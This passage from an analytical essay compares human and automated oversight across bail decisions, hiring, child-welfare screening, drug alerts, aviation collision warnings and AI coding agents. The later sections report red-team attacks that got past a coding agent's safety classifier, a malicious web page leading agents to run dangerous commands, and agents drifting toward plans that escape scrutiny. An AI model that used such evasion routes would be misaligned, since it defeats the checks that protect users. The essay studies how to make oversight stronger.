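This method assumes that the tests are equally hard and that one test does not affect the next. A tester who has just caught a dangerous command may check the following prompts more carefully. Separating testers' skill from their thresholds would also require their responses to harmless prompts.

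An experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closer to what is needed. Yan asked people without a software background to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 people who approved or refused each action blocked 59.6 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task and allowed 94.1 per cent of the required ones. If these were the rates of a single overseer, d′ would be about 1.8.

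The participants did far better than Anthropic's testers, but the tasks differ too much for a fair comparison. Yan used only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language, and seven of them called for a refusal. Those seven also varied in difficulty. 88 per cent of participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while 21 per cent let it announce their trip publicly. Yan reports averages for each group and each action, but a breakdown by person, adjusted for the difficulty of each action, would show how much individual catch rates differ.

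### How agents may erode oversight

The fall from 17 to 5 per cent happened within single sessions. Mitchell and colleagues argue that using agents also does lasting damage to the skills oversight requires. A person who delegates work gets less practice at judging it, while the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can follow. Developers then fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent's plan accurately describes what it will do, or assuming that code which passes its tests is correct. Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar "irony of automation" in 1983, arguing that the more a system handles by itself, the less prepared its operator is for the rare case that needs a person.

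If this is right, overseers' standards will diverge, because heavy users lose more practice than light users. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may train an agent on its users' approvals, and tired users approve plans that read smoothly. Training then favours confident plans that are easy to skim, which receive even less scrutiny. Lenient users give more approvals than strict ones, so their standard could shape the agent everyone uses.

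One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for authority to act partway through a plan. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Both points are reasonable, but how much ability to oversee agents people lose is still unknown, because much of the evidence for lasting harm comes from self-reports and from other uses of AI, such as writing essays.

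### Several overseers on the same case

So far each case has had one overseer. When several people judge the same case, their differences can help, because one may notice what another misses.

*Beyond AI advice* tests a procedure of this kind. A person and an AI judge a case independently, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Across ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection, this was 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice. The second person had to decide in 22 to 49 per cent of cases.

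However, the procedure was worse at stopping the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47 per cent of the time. People who received the advice directly rejected it 80 per cent of the time in the same situation, mostly because they rarely changed their minds at all. The procedure was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases. An organisation that cares mainly about rare, serious faults could reasonably prefer to give people the advice directly, even though this is less accurate overall.

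Differences in threshold contribute less to group decisions than differences in what people notice. Suppose a strict engineer (k = 0.2) and a lenient one (k = 2.2) both review every proposal, their errors are independent, and either can block. Together they catch 93 per cent of faults and block 43 per cent of sound proposals. The lenient engineer adds very little, since the strict one alone would catch 90 per cent of faults and block 42 per cent of sound proposals. If both used the same threshold, set so that together they still blocked 43 per cent of sound proposals, they would catch 96 per cent of faults.

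The pair would catch more faults if they combined their evidence and made one decision. If they block 22 per cent of sound proposals, as before, they catch 91 per cent of faults, compared with 57 per cent when each proposal goes to one of them at random. The figure falls to 83 per cent if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. If they make identical errors, perhaps because both rely on the same misleading summary from the agent, it falls to 76 per cent, which one engineer could achieve alone with the same threshold.

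Different thresholds are useful when two people see the same evidence and a third can settle disagreements. If the strict engineer blocks a proposal and the lenient one would allow it, the evidence is probably borderline, and the company can send the proposal for a closer look. Two engineers with identical evidence and thresholds would never disagree, so the second review would add nothing. These benefits require at least two people per case, but a coding agent's permission prompt usually goes to one engineer and a drug warning to one doctor.

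## What the overseer's own judgement adds

A single overseer can improve on an automated system by knowing something the system doesn't, which economists call *private information*. Suppose a coding agent proposes deleting a folder because a backup holds the same files. An engineer who remembers that the backup failed last week should block the deletion, while an equally strict colleague who hasn't heard about the failure would reasonably allow it.

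Overseers also meet cases the system was not built for. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) describe a tool that helps child protection workers in a Colorado county decide which reports to investigate. It scores each child's risk using the family's past records, not the new allegation. A child with no record can get a low score even when the caller describes clear sexual abuse, which state law requires the workers to investigate.

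Another argument is that people who answer for an outcome should be able to decide it. This is partly a moral claim, which data on accuracy can't settle. But responsibility can also distort decisions. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases, which Albright thinks may be because a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge may expect less blame for a release that the system advised.

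Extra information does not always improve an overseer's judgement. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) distinguish useful facts that a risk tool lacks from noise, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue. Judges are exposed to both, so their discretion improves on the tool only if the useful facts help them more than the noise misleads them.

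### Comparing bail judges with an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025) examined how often bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city overrode an algorithm's recommendations. The judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, and by law they may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. The algorithm scores that risk, mainly from the defendant's age, criminal record and charges, and recommends detention for the highest-risk group. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, 62 judges overrode 12 per cent of release recommendations and 54 per cent of detention recommendations, or 18 per cent overall.

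A judge may override an algorithm because they set a different risk threshold or because they disagree about who is dangerous. Suppose the algorithm recommends releasing 85 of 100 defendants. Two judges could each override ten of its recommendations for these different reasons. The first agrees with the algorithm's ranking of defendants by risk but is stricter, and releases only the safest 75. The second also releases 85, but detains five whom the algorithm would release and releases five whom it would detain.

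To separate these reasons, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. The strict judge released the 75 defendants with the lowest scores, so the misconduct rate is the same as the algorithm's. The other judge's misconduct rate will be lower than the algorithm's if the five swaps were good and higher if they were bad. The comparison therefore measures the judge's skill relative to the algorithm, separately from the judge's threshold.

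### The missing outcomes of detained defendants

The comparison requires knowing what the misconduct rate would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. Judges detained some of the people the algorithm would have released, so nobody can observe what those people would have done.

The researchers estimated the missing outcomes using the way the court assigns cases. Judges work rotating shifts, so defendants arrested at the same time and place are assigned to judges almost at random. If a judge released every defendant with a score below some cut-off, no outcomes would be missing for that group, and its misconduct rate would be the true rate. Because assignment is almost random, that rate would also apply to other judges' defendants with scores below the cut-off.

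Few judges are that lenient, so the researchers extrapolated. For the defendants below a given cut-off, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those released. They fitted a straight line and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent. They repeated this for a range of cut-offs to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's release rate. At 100 per cent release, the estimated misconduct rate was 14.7 per cent for all defendants and 13.8 per cent for those the algorithm recommended releasing.

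The judges' discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent, compared with the algorithm at the same release rates. An estimated 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had chosen at random whom to release, which would have led to a misconduct rate of about 14.7 per cent at any release rate.

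The comparison with chance is much less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the comparison with chance runs from about 42 to 97 per cent of judges. The estimate falls to 41 per cent without an adjustment for the timing of shifts, and to 20 per cent if only missed court dates count as misconduct. In similar checks, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm stayed between 74 and 98 per cent.

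The estimates also imply, surprisingly, that the people judges detained were safer on average than those they released, though the margin of error is wide enough for the opposite to be true. Released defendants had a misconduct rate of 15.9 per cent. For the rate among all defendants to be 14.7 per cent, the 17 per cent whom judges detained would have had a rate of only about 9 per cent. But the margin of error on the 14.7 per cent allows a rate of up to about 20 per cent among the detained, which would make them the more dangerous group on average. The evidence that most judges did worse than the algorithm is fairly strong, but the evidence that most could have done as well by tossing a coin is much weaker.

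### What the better judges used

A judge's override rate did not indicate how good the judge's judgement was. Angelova and colleagues sorted the judges into a high-skill and a low-skill group, and the two groups overrode at similar rates, for defendants with similar scores. The groups differed in which individual defendants they chose for overrides.

The researchers trained a model to predict the decisions of high-skill and low-skill judges from the algorithm's inputs. The predicted decisions of the two groups would have led to almost the same misconduct rate. The high-skill judges' actual decisions were better than their predicted ones, while the low-skill judges' were worse. The difference between the groups therefore probably comes from information the algorithm did not use.

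Judges usually decide from a written report before a hearing that lasts less than five minutes. The report includes details that the algorithm ignores, such as the defendant's address and signs of mental illness. A court officer can also note aggravating factors, such as a threat to a victim.

| | High-skill judges | Low-skill judges |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct rate compared with the algorithm's | 1.5 points lower | 3.5 points higher |
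| Release rate if the defendant lives out of state | 3 points lower | 9 points lower |
| Release rate if the charge involves violence against an adult | 4 points lower | 2 points lower |
| Release rate if the report notes an aggravating factor | 0.5 points lower | 2 points higher |
| Release rate after an unrelated shocking case | 0.2 points higher | 5.6 points lower |

An out-of-state address did little to predict misconduct, but violent charges and aggravating factors did predict it. The low-skill judges therefore gave too much weight to the address and too little to the charges and aggravating factors. In the shocking cases, a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. These cases gave almost no information about the next person in court, yet low-skill judges released fewer people over the following four shifts. This is an example of occasion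 noise, although the difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill group reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances, and less to race. They were also 9 points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment and 13 points more likely to require supervision. If those conditions prevent misconduct, part of the high-skill judges' advantage came from the conditions they set rather than their choice of whom to release.

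The details recorded in the reports explain almost none of the high-skill judges' 1.5-point advantage, so most of what they used remains unknown. The advantage may be overstated, because the researchers sorted and scored the judges on the same cases. The label "high-skill" is also generous, because it covers every judge with more than a 10 per cent estimated chance of beating the algorithm, and some of them may have been more likely than not to do worse.

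### Exceptions to a hiring test

Interviews give hiring managers private information about applicants. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018) examined how well managers used this information at 15 firms filling similar low-skilled service jobs, comparable to data entry or call centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from best to worst. The firms encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whom they preferred.

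A manager makes an *exception* by hiring an applicant over one with a better colour. For each hire, Hoffman and colleagues counted one exception for every better-rated applicant passed over, then divided the total by the largest number possible for that group of applicants and number of jobs. Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and a yellow. The yellow was hired ahead of three greens, which makes three exceptions. The worst possible choice, both reds and one yellow, would make 19, so the exception rate is 3/19, or 16 per cent. Hiring a red instead of the yellow would double the rate to 32 per cent. The average rate in the data was 22 per cent.

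New employees stayed about 25 per cent longer after firms introduced the test, a useful gain in jobs where the median completed stay was 99 days and training took several weeks. But managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Among managers at the same location with similar groups of applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) went with stays about 6 per cent shorter, or roughly six days on a typical stay.

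These managers may have made exceptions because their green applicants happened to be weak. To check, the researchers compared applicants whom a manager passed over one month and hired later with the people hired ahead of them. If the exceptions had reflected good private information, the people hired first should have stayed longer. Instead, passed-over greens stayed 4 per cent longer than the yellows hired first, though that difference could be chance. When a manager had hired a red first, passed-over greens stayed about 14 per cent longer than the red, and passed-over yellows about 12 per cent longer.

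Output per hour, available for about a quarter of the hires, gave no sign that managers had accepted shorter stays in return for more productive workers. The data do not include job offers, so a green applicant who turned down a job looks the same as one the manager rejected. The main result still held among groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where managers were less likely to run out of green applicants willing to take the job.

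### Why the exception rate was informative

In Hoffman and colleagues' model, managers make more exceptions if they have better private information, but also if they are biased or mistaken. The managers who made more exceptions made worse hires, which suggests that bias and mistakes explain much of the difference in how often managers made exceptions. If better information were the main reason, their hires should have been better.

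The exception rate also excludes overrides that come only from being stricter, a harmless source that affected the bail judges. The judge who released 75 defendants instead of 85 overrode more often for this reason. A manager cannot make more exceptions this way, because the number of jobs determines how many people the manager hires.

The number of people studied may also matter, since there were 445 hiring managers but only 62 judges. In the bail study, as in the hiring study, people who overrode more tended to do worse, with these judges somewhat less likely to be in the high-skill group. But the estimate was very imprecise. For a judge with an override rate 10 points higher, the chance of being in that group could be anywhere from 47 points lower to 18 points higher. A weak link between frequent overrides and poor judgement could exist in both settings.

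Even in hiring, the link is an average across managers, so a high exception rate does not prove that a particular manager chooses badly.

### Overriding scores that a fault had made wrong

Overseers may be most valuable when the system breaks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. A tool scores each case from 1 to 20, using records such as the family's past contact with welfare services. The highest-risk cases are flagged "mandatory", and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. For more than a year, a software fault gave the tool some wrong inputs, making some scores too high or too low. The researchers later calculated the correct scores.

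Staff investigated 66 per cent of all flagged cases but only 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the other families in that range, so the extra attention seems to have been justified.

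These figures give a rough estimate of staff skill if we treat the recalculated score as correct. For mistaken flags, staff had a catch rate of 43 per cent and a false override rate of at most 34 per cent, which gives a d′ of only about 0.25. For scores that were too low, d′ was about 0.8. Staff still followed most of the mistaken flags, so their judgement prevented only part of the damage from the fault.

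The staff's private information came partly from the system's own data, since they could open the county's records and see the correct family history even when the tool had read it wrongly. They also heard the call. They may have reached a different view from better evidence without ever realising that a score was faulty. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these staff had learned the job before the tool arrived, and that people trained with it might rely on it more. Mitchell and colleagues raise a similar concern about lost practice with AI agents.

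The hotline evidence doesn't establish that staff were more accurate than the tool overall. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, first found the tool alone 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff who used it. When the county supplied corrected data, the tool alone was 2 points less accurate. The finding that staff narrowed the racial gap in investigations still held after the correction. Following the tool alone would have led to investigations of 68 per cent of Black children and 50 per cent of white children, while staff using the tool investigated 50 and 43 per cent. Stapleton and colleagues add that the tool predicts whether a child will later enter foster care, which staff were not trying to predict, so scoring them on it is not a fair test of their work.

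### When discretion pays

The overseers' private information was much more valuable in some of these settings than in others. Child protection staff knew the caller's allegation, which is often decisive and which the tool did not use. The bail algorithm already used many of the facts that predict misconduct, and judges had only a written report and a few minutes to find more. Recruiters could learn a lot from an interview, but they did not usually supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn which of their exceptions were mistakes.

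Grimon and Mills provide the best evidence that people and a tool can work well together. In the Colorado county, they randomly assigned whether workers had access to the risk score for each of 4,681 reported children. Teams of about five discussed each report. Hospital admissions for injury were 21 per cent lower among children whose scores were available. A broader index of harm was also lower, though that result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

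The workers achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores, not by following the score. They investigated the same share of reports as before and did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Children they decided not to investigate later came to less harm than those passed over without the tool, and investigators found injuries more often in the children they did visit. Notes from the meetings suggest that, with the score, workers no longer had to search through family history and could concentrate on what had changed.

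However, the experiment randomised access to the score, not the workers' discretion. The law did not allow the county to act on the score alone, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate the results of doing so. They conclude that workers with the tool probably did better than the tool would have done alone, but this is less certain than the finding that the tool helped the workers.

The system's quality matters as much as the overseer's. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised trial of a risk tool in a court. Following the tool's advice would have led to more errors than unaided human decisions, largely through unnecessary cash bail, so overriding it would often have been right. Yet showing people the advice did not significantly change the rate of errors in either direction.

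### Finding good judgement in advance

If only a few overseers use discretion well, an organisation would want to identify them before giving them freedom to override. In the bail study, judges' backgrounds offered little help: experience, sex, race, political party, a law degree and past work as a prosecutor did not significantly predict which judges were in the high-skill group. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in it, but with eight characteristics tested, there was about a one in three chance of at least one such result by luck. The difference was also no longer significant when the researchers considered all the characteristics together.

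Judges' past results were more useful for predicting their later performance. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. For every point by which a judge's estimated misconduct rate exceeded the algorithm's in the earlier half, the gap in the later half was 0.69 points on average. After allowing for chance, the correlation between predicted and true later performance was 0.64. So skill at overriding is partly a lasting trait. Chan and colleagues' work on radiologists suggests the same about skill at diagnosis.

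But even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the researchers considered the estimates for individual judges generally too imprecise to rank them reliably. A court could use such records to choose a group of judges who would probably do better than the rest, but it could still misjudge many of the individuals in that group. It couldn't assess newly appointed judges this way, because they have no records.

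## Standardised thresholds

If overseers need different amounts of evidence before overriding an AI, their organisation can try to set a common threshold. It can write a rule about when to override, grade warnings by severity, install hard stops that overseers cannot simply dismiss, or have an automated check make the decision.

| Method | What the organisation decides | What the overseer still decides |
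|---|---|---|
| Written rule | When an override is allowed | Whether the case fits the rule |
| Graded warnings | How serious each warning is | Whether to override |
| Hard stop | That nobody can dismiss the warning alone | Whether to ask for an exception, if there is one |
| Automated check | Every ordinary case | Only the cases the check hands back |

Many systems combine these methods. At Allegheny County's child-maltreatment hotline, for example, a written rule defined the "mandatory" cases, and a requirement for supervisor approval served as a hard stop.

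### Graded warnings

Grading warnings by severity removes the least discretion from the overseer. It gives everyone the same estimate of one factor in the override rule, the harm from dismissing a correct warning. Two doctors who would have judged the danger of a drug combination differently now start from the same grade, though they can still disagree about how likely the warning is to be wrong for their patient.

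The evidence that grading changes behaviour is mixed. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, found that hospital prescribers complied more with graded warnings. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 articles on how often prescribers changed an order after computerised advice, and saw no clear benefit from grading. Requiring a reason for each override or offering shortcuts for common corrections did not seem to help either. Only matching the advice to people's roles appeared to raise acceptance, mainly by sending warnings to a pharmacist, who could then discuss them with the prescriber.

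Prescribers accepted 39 per cent of the pop-up warnings that interrupted them and 62 per cent of the advice that reached them in other ways. The second figure comes from only seven studies, four of which used pharmacists. Hussain and colleagues point out that pharmacists filter out irrelevant warnings. Prescribers may therefore have accepted more of the advice because more of it was right, without any change in their thresholds.

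The way researchers count acceptance affects the reported rate about as much as the design of the warning does. Some count only clicks on the warning itself, and others also count later changes to the order. In three studies that measured acceptance both ways, including later changes raised the rate from 26 to 41 per cent, from 40 to 66 per cent and from 18 to 47 per cent.

### How a near hard stop changes the threshold

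A full hard stop blocks the order. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's medical centre, describes a milder "nearly hard stop", which blocks it unless the clinician justifies it by a deliberately inconvenient method. In the cost rule, the inconvenience is an extra cost, f, that the doctor pays for every override, right or wrong. Overriding is then the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × C_f + f < p × C_m

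which gives

p > (C_f + f) / (C_f + C_m).

In the drug warning example, dismissing a sound warning does 9 units of harm and obeying a needless one does 1. If overriding carries an inconvenience worth 0.5 units, the threshold rises from 0.90 to 0.95. If the inconvenience is worth 1, the threshold rises to 1 and the doctor never overrides. But if the patient urgently needs the drug, so that going without it also does 9 units of harm, the same inconvenience of 1 raises the threshold only from 0.50 to 0.56. In theory, a near hard stop discourages the overrides that matter little and hardly affects the urgent ones.

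### The Pennsylvania trial

*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial of such a stop, which the two had published with colleagues the year before. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Nearly 2,000 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals took part, almost all of them resident physicians.

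Half of the clinicians received an on-screen alert if they placed an order that would have combined the drugs. The alert described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. Clinicians could get past it by phoning the pharmacist or by stating that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, though they used the second route for only seven alerts. The other half worked under the existing practice, in which a pharmacist phoned them about the risk.

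| | Near hard stop | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts, or orders that would have triggered one | 194 | 148 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 57% | 14% |
| Patients with a delayed or missed treatment | 4 | None reported |

Strom and Schinnar write that the first group was 88 per cent less likely to reorder the drug, but that figure refers to the odds. Clinicians in the first group placed 43 per cent of orders again, compared with 86 per cent in the other group. Even this may overstate the stop's effect, because a ten-minute window would miss any order that a clinician in the other group changed after a later call from the pharmacist. The effect was also largest in the first three months and then declined steadily, so clinicians seem to have got used to the stop much as they get used to ordinary warnings.

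The university's ethics board at first questioned whether the trial was ethical, because it seemed obvious that the stop would work and the comparison group would lose out. After about six months, the same board ended the trial to protect the patients whose clinicians had the stop. One of those patients got the antibiotic three days late. Another, critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two more got warfarin one and three days late. The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused.

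In these four cases, clinicians obeyed a warning that was wrong for the patient, although the cost rule suggests that a near hard stop should hardly affect urgent cases. Perhaps the clinicians did not recognise the urgency, or gave up when the window appeared.

Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that it is unclear whether the stop did more harm than good, because nobody measured how much bleeding it prevented. As a rough estimate, if patients avoided the combination at the same rate as clinicians abandoned orders, the stop spared about 23 of the 52 patients, or about six for each patient with a delay. The stop would then have been harmful overall only if a delay was more than about six times as bad as exposure to both drugs.

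Few studies of prescribing alerts could answer such a question. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies. Of these, 58 reported better prescribing, but only 11 measured patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit. Most of the 69 did not meet the review's quality standards.

The hospitals went back to the pharmacist's call. Penn Medicine says about 300 patients a year still receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients.

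### Passwords in Hokkaido

At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, doctors who wanted to override a warning about a contraindicated pair of drugs had to get that day's password from a hospital pharmacist and then enter a reason. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) examined a year of these warnings in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*.

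The software logged 1,449 warnings, but many were repeats. Some doctors thought the "cancel" button would dismiss the warning, found that it had cancelled their order, and started again. After merging repeats for the same doctor, patient and pair of drugs, the researchers had 170 warnings. Doctors overrode 111 of them (65 per cent) and cancelled the order in the other 59.

Carelessness cannot explain many of these overrides, since each required a call to a pharmacist. Doctors also responded differently to different drug pairs, overriding 35 of 43 warnings about statins and fibrates, two kinds of cholesterol drug, but only 7 of 17 about an iron supplement taken with a drug for diarrhoea. The medical records showed no harm from the overridden combinations up to 28 months later, but with only 111 overrides, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3 per cent.

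Nasuhara and colleagues conclude that the password is useful for safety, but their study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the 111 orders doctors would have placed without the password. The required reasons added little information, because nearly all the doctors chose "others".

A hard stop can also leave differences between overseers in place. One doctor may phone the pharmacist readily while another abandons the order to avoid the call. Neither hospital's results show whether this happened, because the Pennsylvania trial compared groups and the Hokkaido researchers had no details about individual doctors.

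### Collision warnings in the air

Airliners carry TCAS, a system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. If another aircraft comes too close, TCAS first issues a traffic advisory, which alerts the crew. If a collision threatens, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The two aircraft receive opposite instructions, so if one crew overrides its instruction, the other crew's can become wrong.

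On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo aircraft carrying two were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was handling all the region's traffic alone while a colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual collision alert on the radar screens, and the controller was busy with a third aircraft and a faulty telephone line.

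The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS issues "climb" to the Tupolev and "descend" to the Boeing |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the instruction to climb, and the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
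| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear the message |
| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" to the Tupolev, which keeps descending |

All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died. The Boeing's crew had received no instruction from the controller and followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew received conflicting instructions from TCAS and the controller, and followed the controller.

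The aircraft collided because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. A rule giving priority to either one would have prevented the collision. If the Tupolev had climbed as TCAS instructed, the aircraft would have separated. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction to descend, though late, would also have prevented the collision if TCAS had not told the Boeing to descend too.

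No such rule was clear at the time. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a resolution advisory, but it also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions and TCAS as an aid when there was no contact with a controller. The BFU found the international regulations incomplete and partly contradictory. US regulations, by contrast, already required pilots to follow TCAS, according to aviation writer James Albright's *Case study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*. Two Japanese airliners with 677 people on board had nearly collided in similar circumstances 17 months earlier.

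A clear rule might not have been enough either. Soon after the accident, David Learmount, a journalist at Flight International, spoke to pilots from British, Danish and Russian airlines, the Royal Air Force and two European pilots' unions. They said they would probably have followed the controller too, even though the Western pilots knew their procedures required the opposite. None of the airlines Learmount contacted regularly trained its crews for an urgent order from a controller that contradicted TCAS. The pilots were predicting their own behaviour, and they were relying on an early timeline that wrongly put the TCAS advisory before the controller's order.

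In October 2002 the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow a resolution advisory whatever the controller says, unless complying is too dangerous. According to *Überlingen*, an article by the flight company MiGFlug, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN aviation agency, gave advisories precedence over controllers in November 2003. In its final report six months later, the BFU still asked ICAO for uniform and unambiguous procedures. It proposed that pilots respond to an advisory immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to it. A pilot might need the exception if descending would bring the aircraft too close to the ground.

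A critic writing in FlightGlobal objected that a compulsory manoeuvre must be known to work, and that TCAS can fail when three or more aircraft are in conflict. The critic also considered Überlingen a perfect occasion for TCAS to reverse its instructions once the Tupolev kept descending, which it didn't do. These objections matter because a crew that must obey the system loses a way to correct it. But they support better software and a narrow exception more than letting each crew choose, since a crew that departs from the advisory does not know whether the other crew will do the same.

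### Replacing approval with an automated check

In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check called auto mode the default for many users of its coding agent, Claude Code. A classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) reviews each action the agent proposes and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode.

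An automated check standardises the threshold fully, because it applies the same one to everyone who uses it. Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, turned on Claude Code's automated check for all 550 employees so that their protection would no longer depend on hand-written lists of permitted commands. The threshold is less uniform across all Claude Code users, because those who had already chosen another default could keep it.

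In the experiment where paid testers stopped 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it would have allowed. These figures imply that testers did worse on the commands the classifier missed, stopping 5 per cent of them compared with 15 per cent of those it blocked. Requiring approval from both for every command would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to only 89.6 per cent.

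Anthropic doesn't give the classifier's false override rate in this experiment, so the classifier's threshold is as uncertain as the testers'. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10 per cent of sessions included at least one block, but nobody has reported how many of those blocks were unnecessary.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and another AI model graded the harm. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

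When everyone relies on the same check, they all share its errors. Suppose 100 engineers' agents all propose the same dangerous command, perhaps because they read the same malicious web page. If each engineer has an independent 13.6 per cent chance of stopping it, about 14 of them will, and they can warn the rest. If one classifier always gives the same answer, it stops either all 100 commands or none. On average the classifier stops 89 commands instead of 14, but there is an 11 per cent chance that every agent runs the command and no engineer sees it in advance.

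Attackers can look for such gaps. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed attacks to get past the classifier, which at first missed 12 per cent of them. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the environment it was protecting, and the miss rate fell to 7 per cent. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. A repair like this reaches every user at once, which is much faster than retraining 100 engineers.

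In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. For hard stops, such as sending secrets outside the company, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic also advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. These arrangements are vulnerable to Bainbridge's irony of automation, since people get only the rare and difficult cases.

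### AI overseers with different thresholds

Automated checks are consistent only if they all use the same model in the same way. The five language models that Chen and colleagues tested all caught nearly every planted error in restaurant recommendations, but they differed widely in how many sound recommendations they rejected. When a recommendation came without an explanation of how it was produced, false override rates ranged from 22 per cent for one of the two Anthropic models to 58 per cent for a model from Alibaba. With the most detailed explanation, they ranged from 30 to 96 per cent.

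A company that switched from the Anthropic model to the Alibaba one could more than double the amount of good work it sends back, whether the models differed in threshold, skill or both.

Labelling each customer review with the name of the restaurant it described lowered the false override rate under the most detailed account from 96 to 65 per cent for the Alibaba model and from 58 to 30 per cent for a Google model. The models had often rejected a sound recommendation because they couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. The Alibaba model was almost equally confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and when it rightly accepted one, so its stated confidence would not have helped anyone find the mistakes.

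Chen and colleagues recommend choosing an AI overseer by how much harm its errors would do. Across the five models, in every 1,000 recommendations, half of them faulty, a detailed account eliminated about 7 misses but added about 105 false overrides. The extra suspicion is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false override. People have to make that judgement before they install the check, because afterwards the same threshold applies to every case.

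### When a fixed rule works better than judgement

The simplest fixed rule is to follow every recommendation, as pilots must do with TCAS. Let H be the overseers' catch rate and F their false override rate when they are free to decide. As before, b is the share of recommendations that are faulty. The rule costs b × C_m per recommendation, because every fault gets through. Free choice costs b × (1 − H) × C_m in misses and (1 − b) × F × C_f in false overrides. The rule is therefore cheaper when

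[(1 − b)/b] × (C_f/C_m) > H/F.

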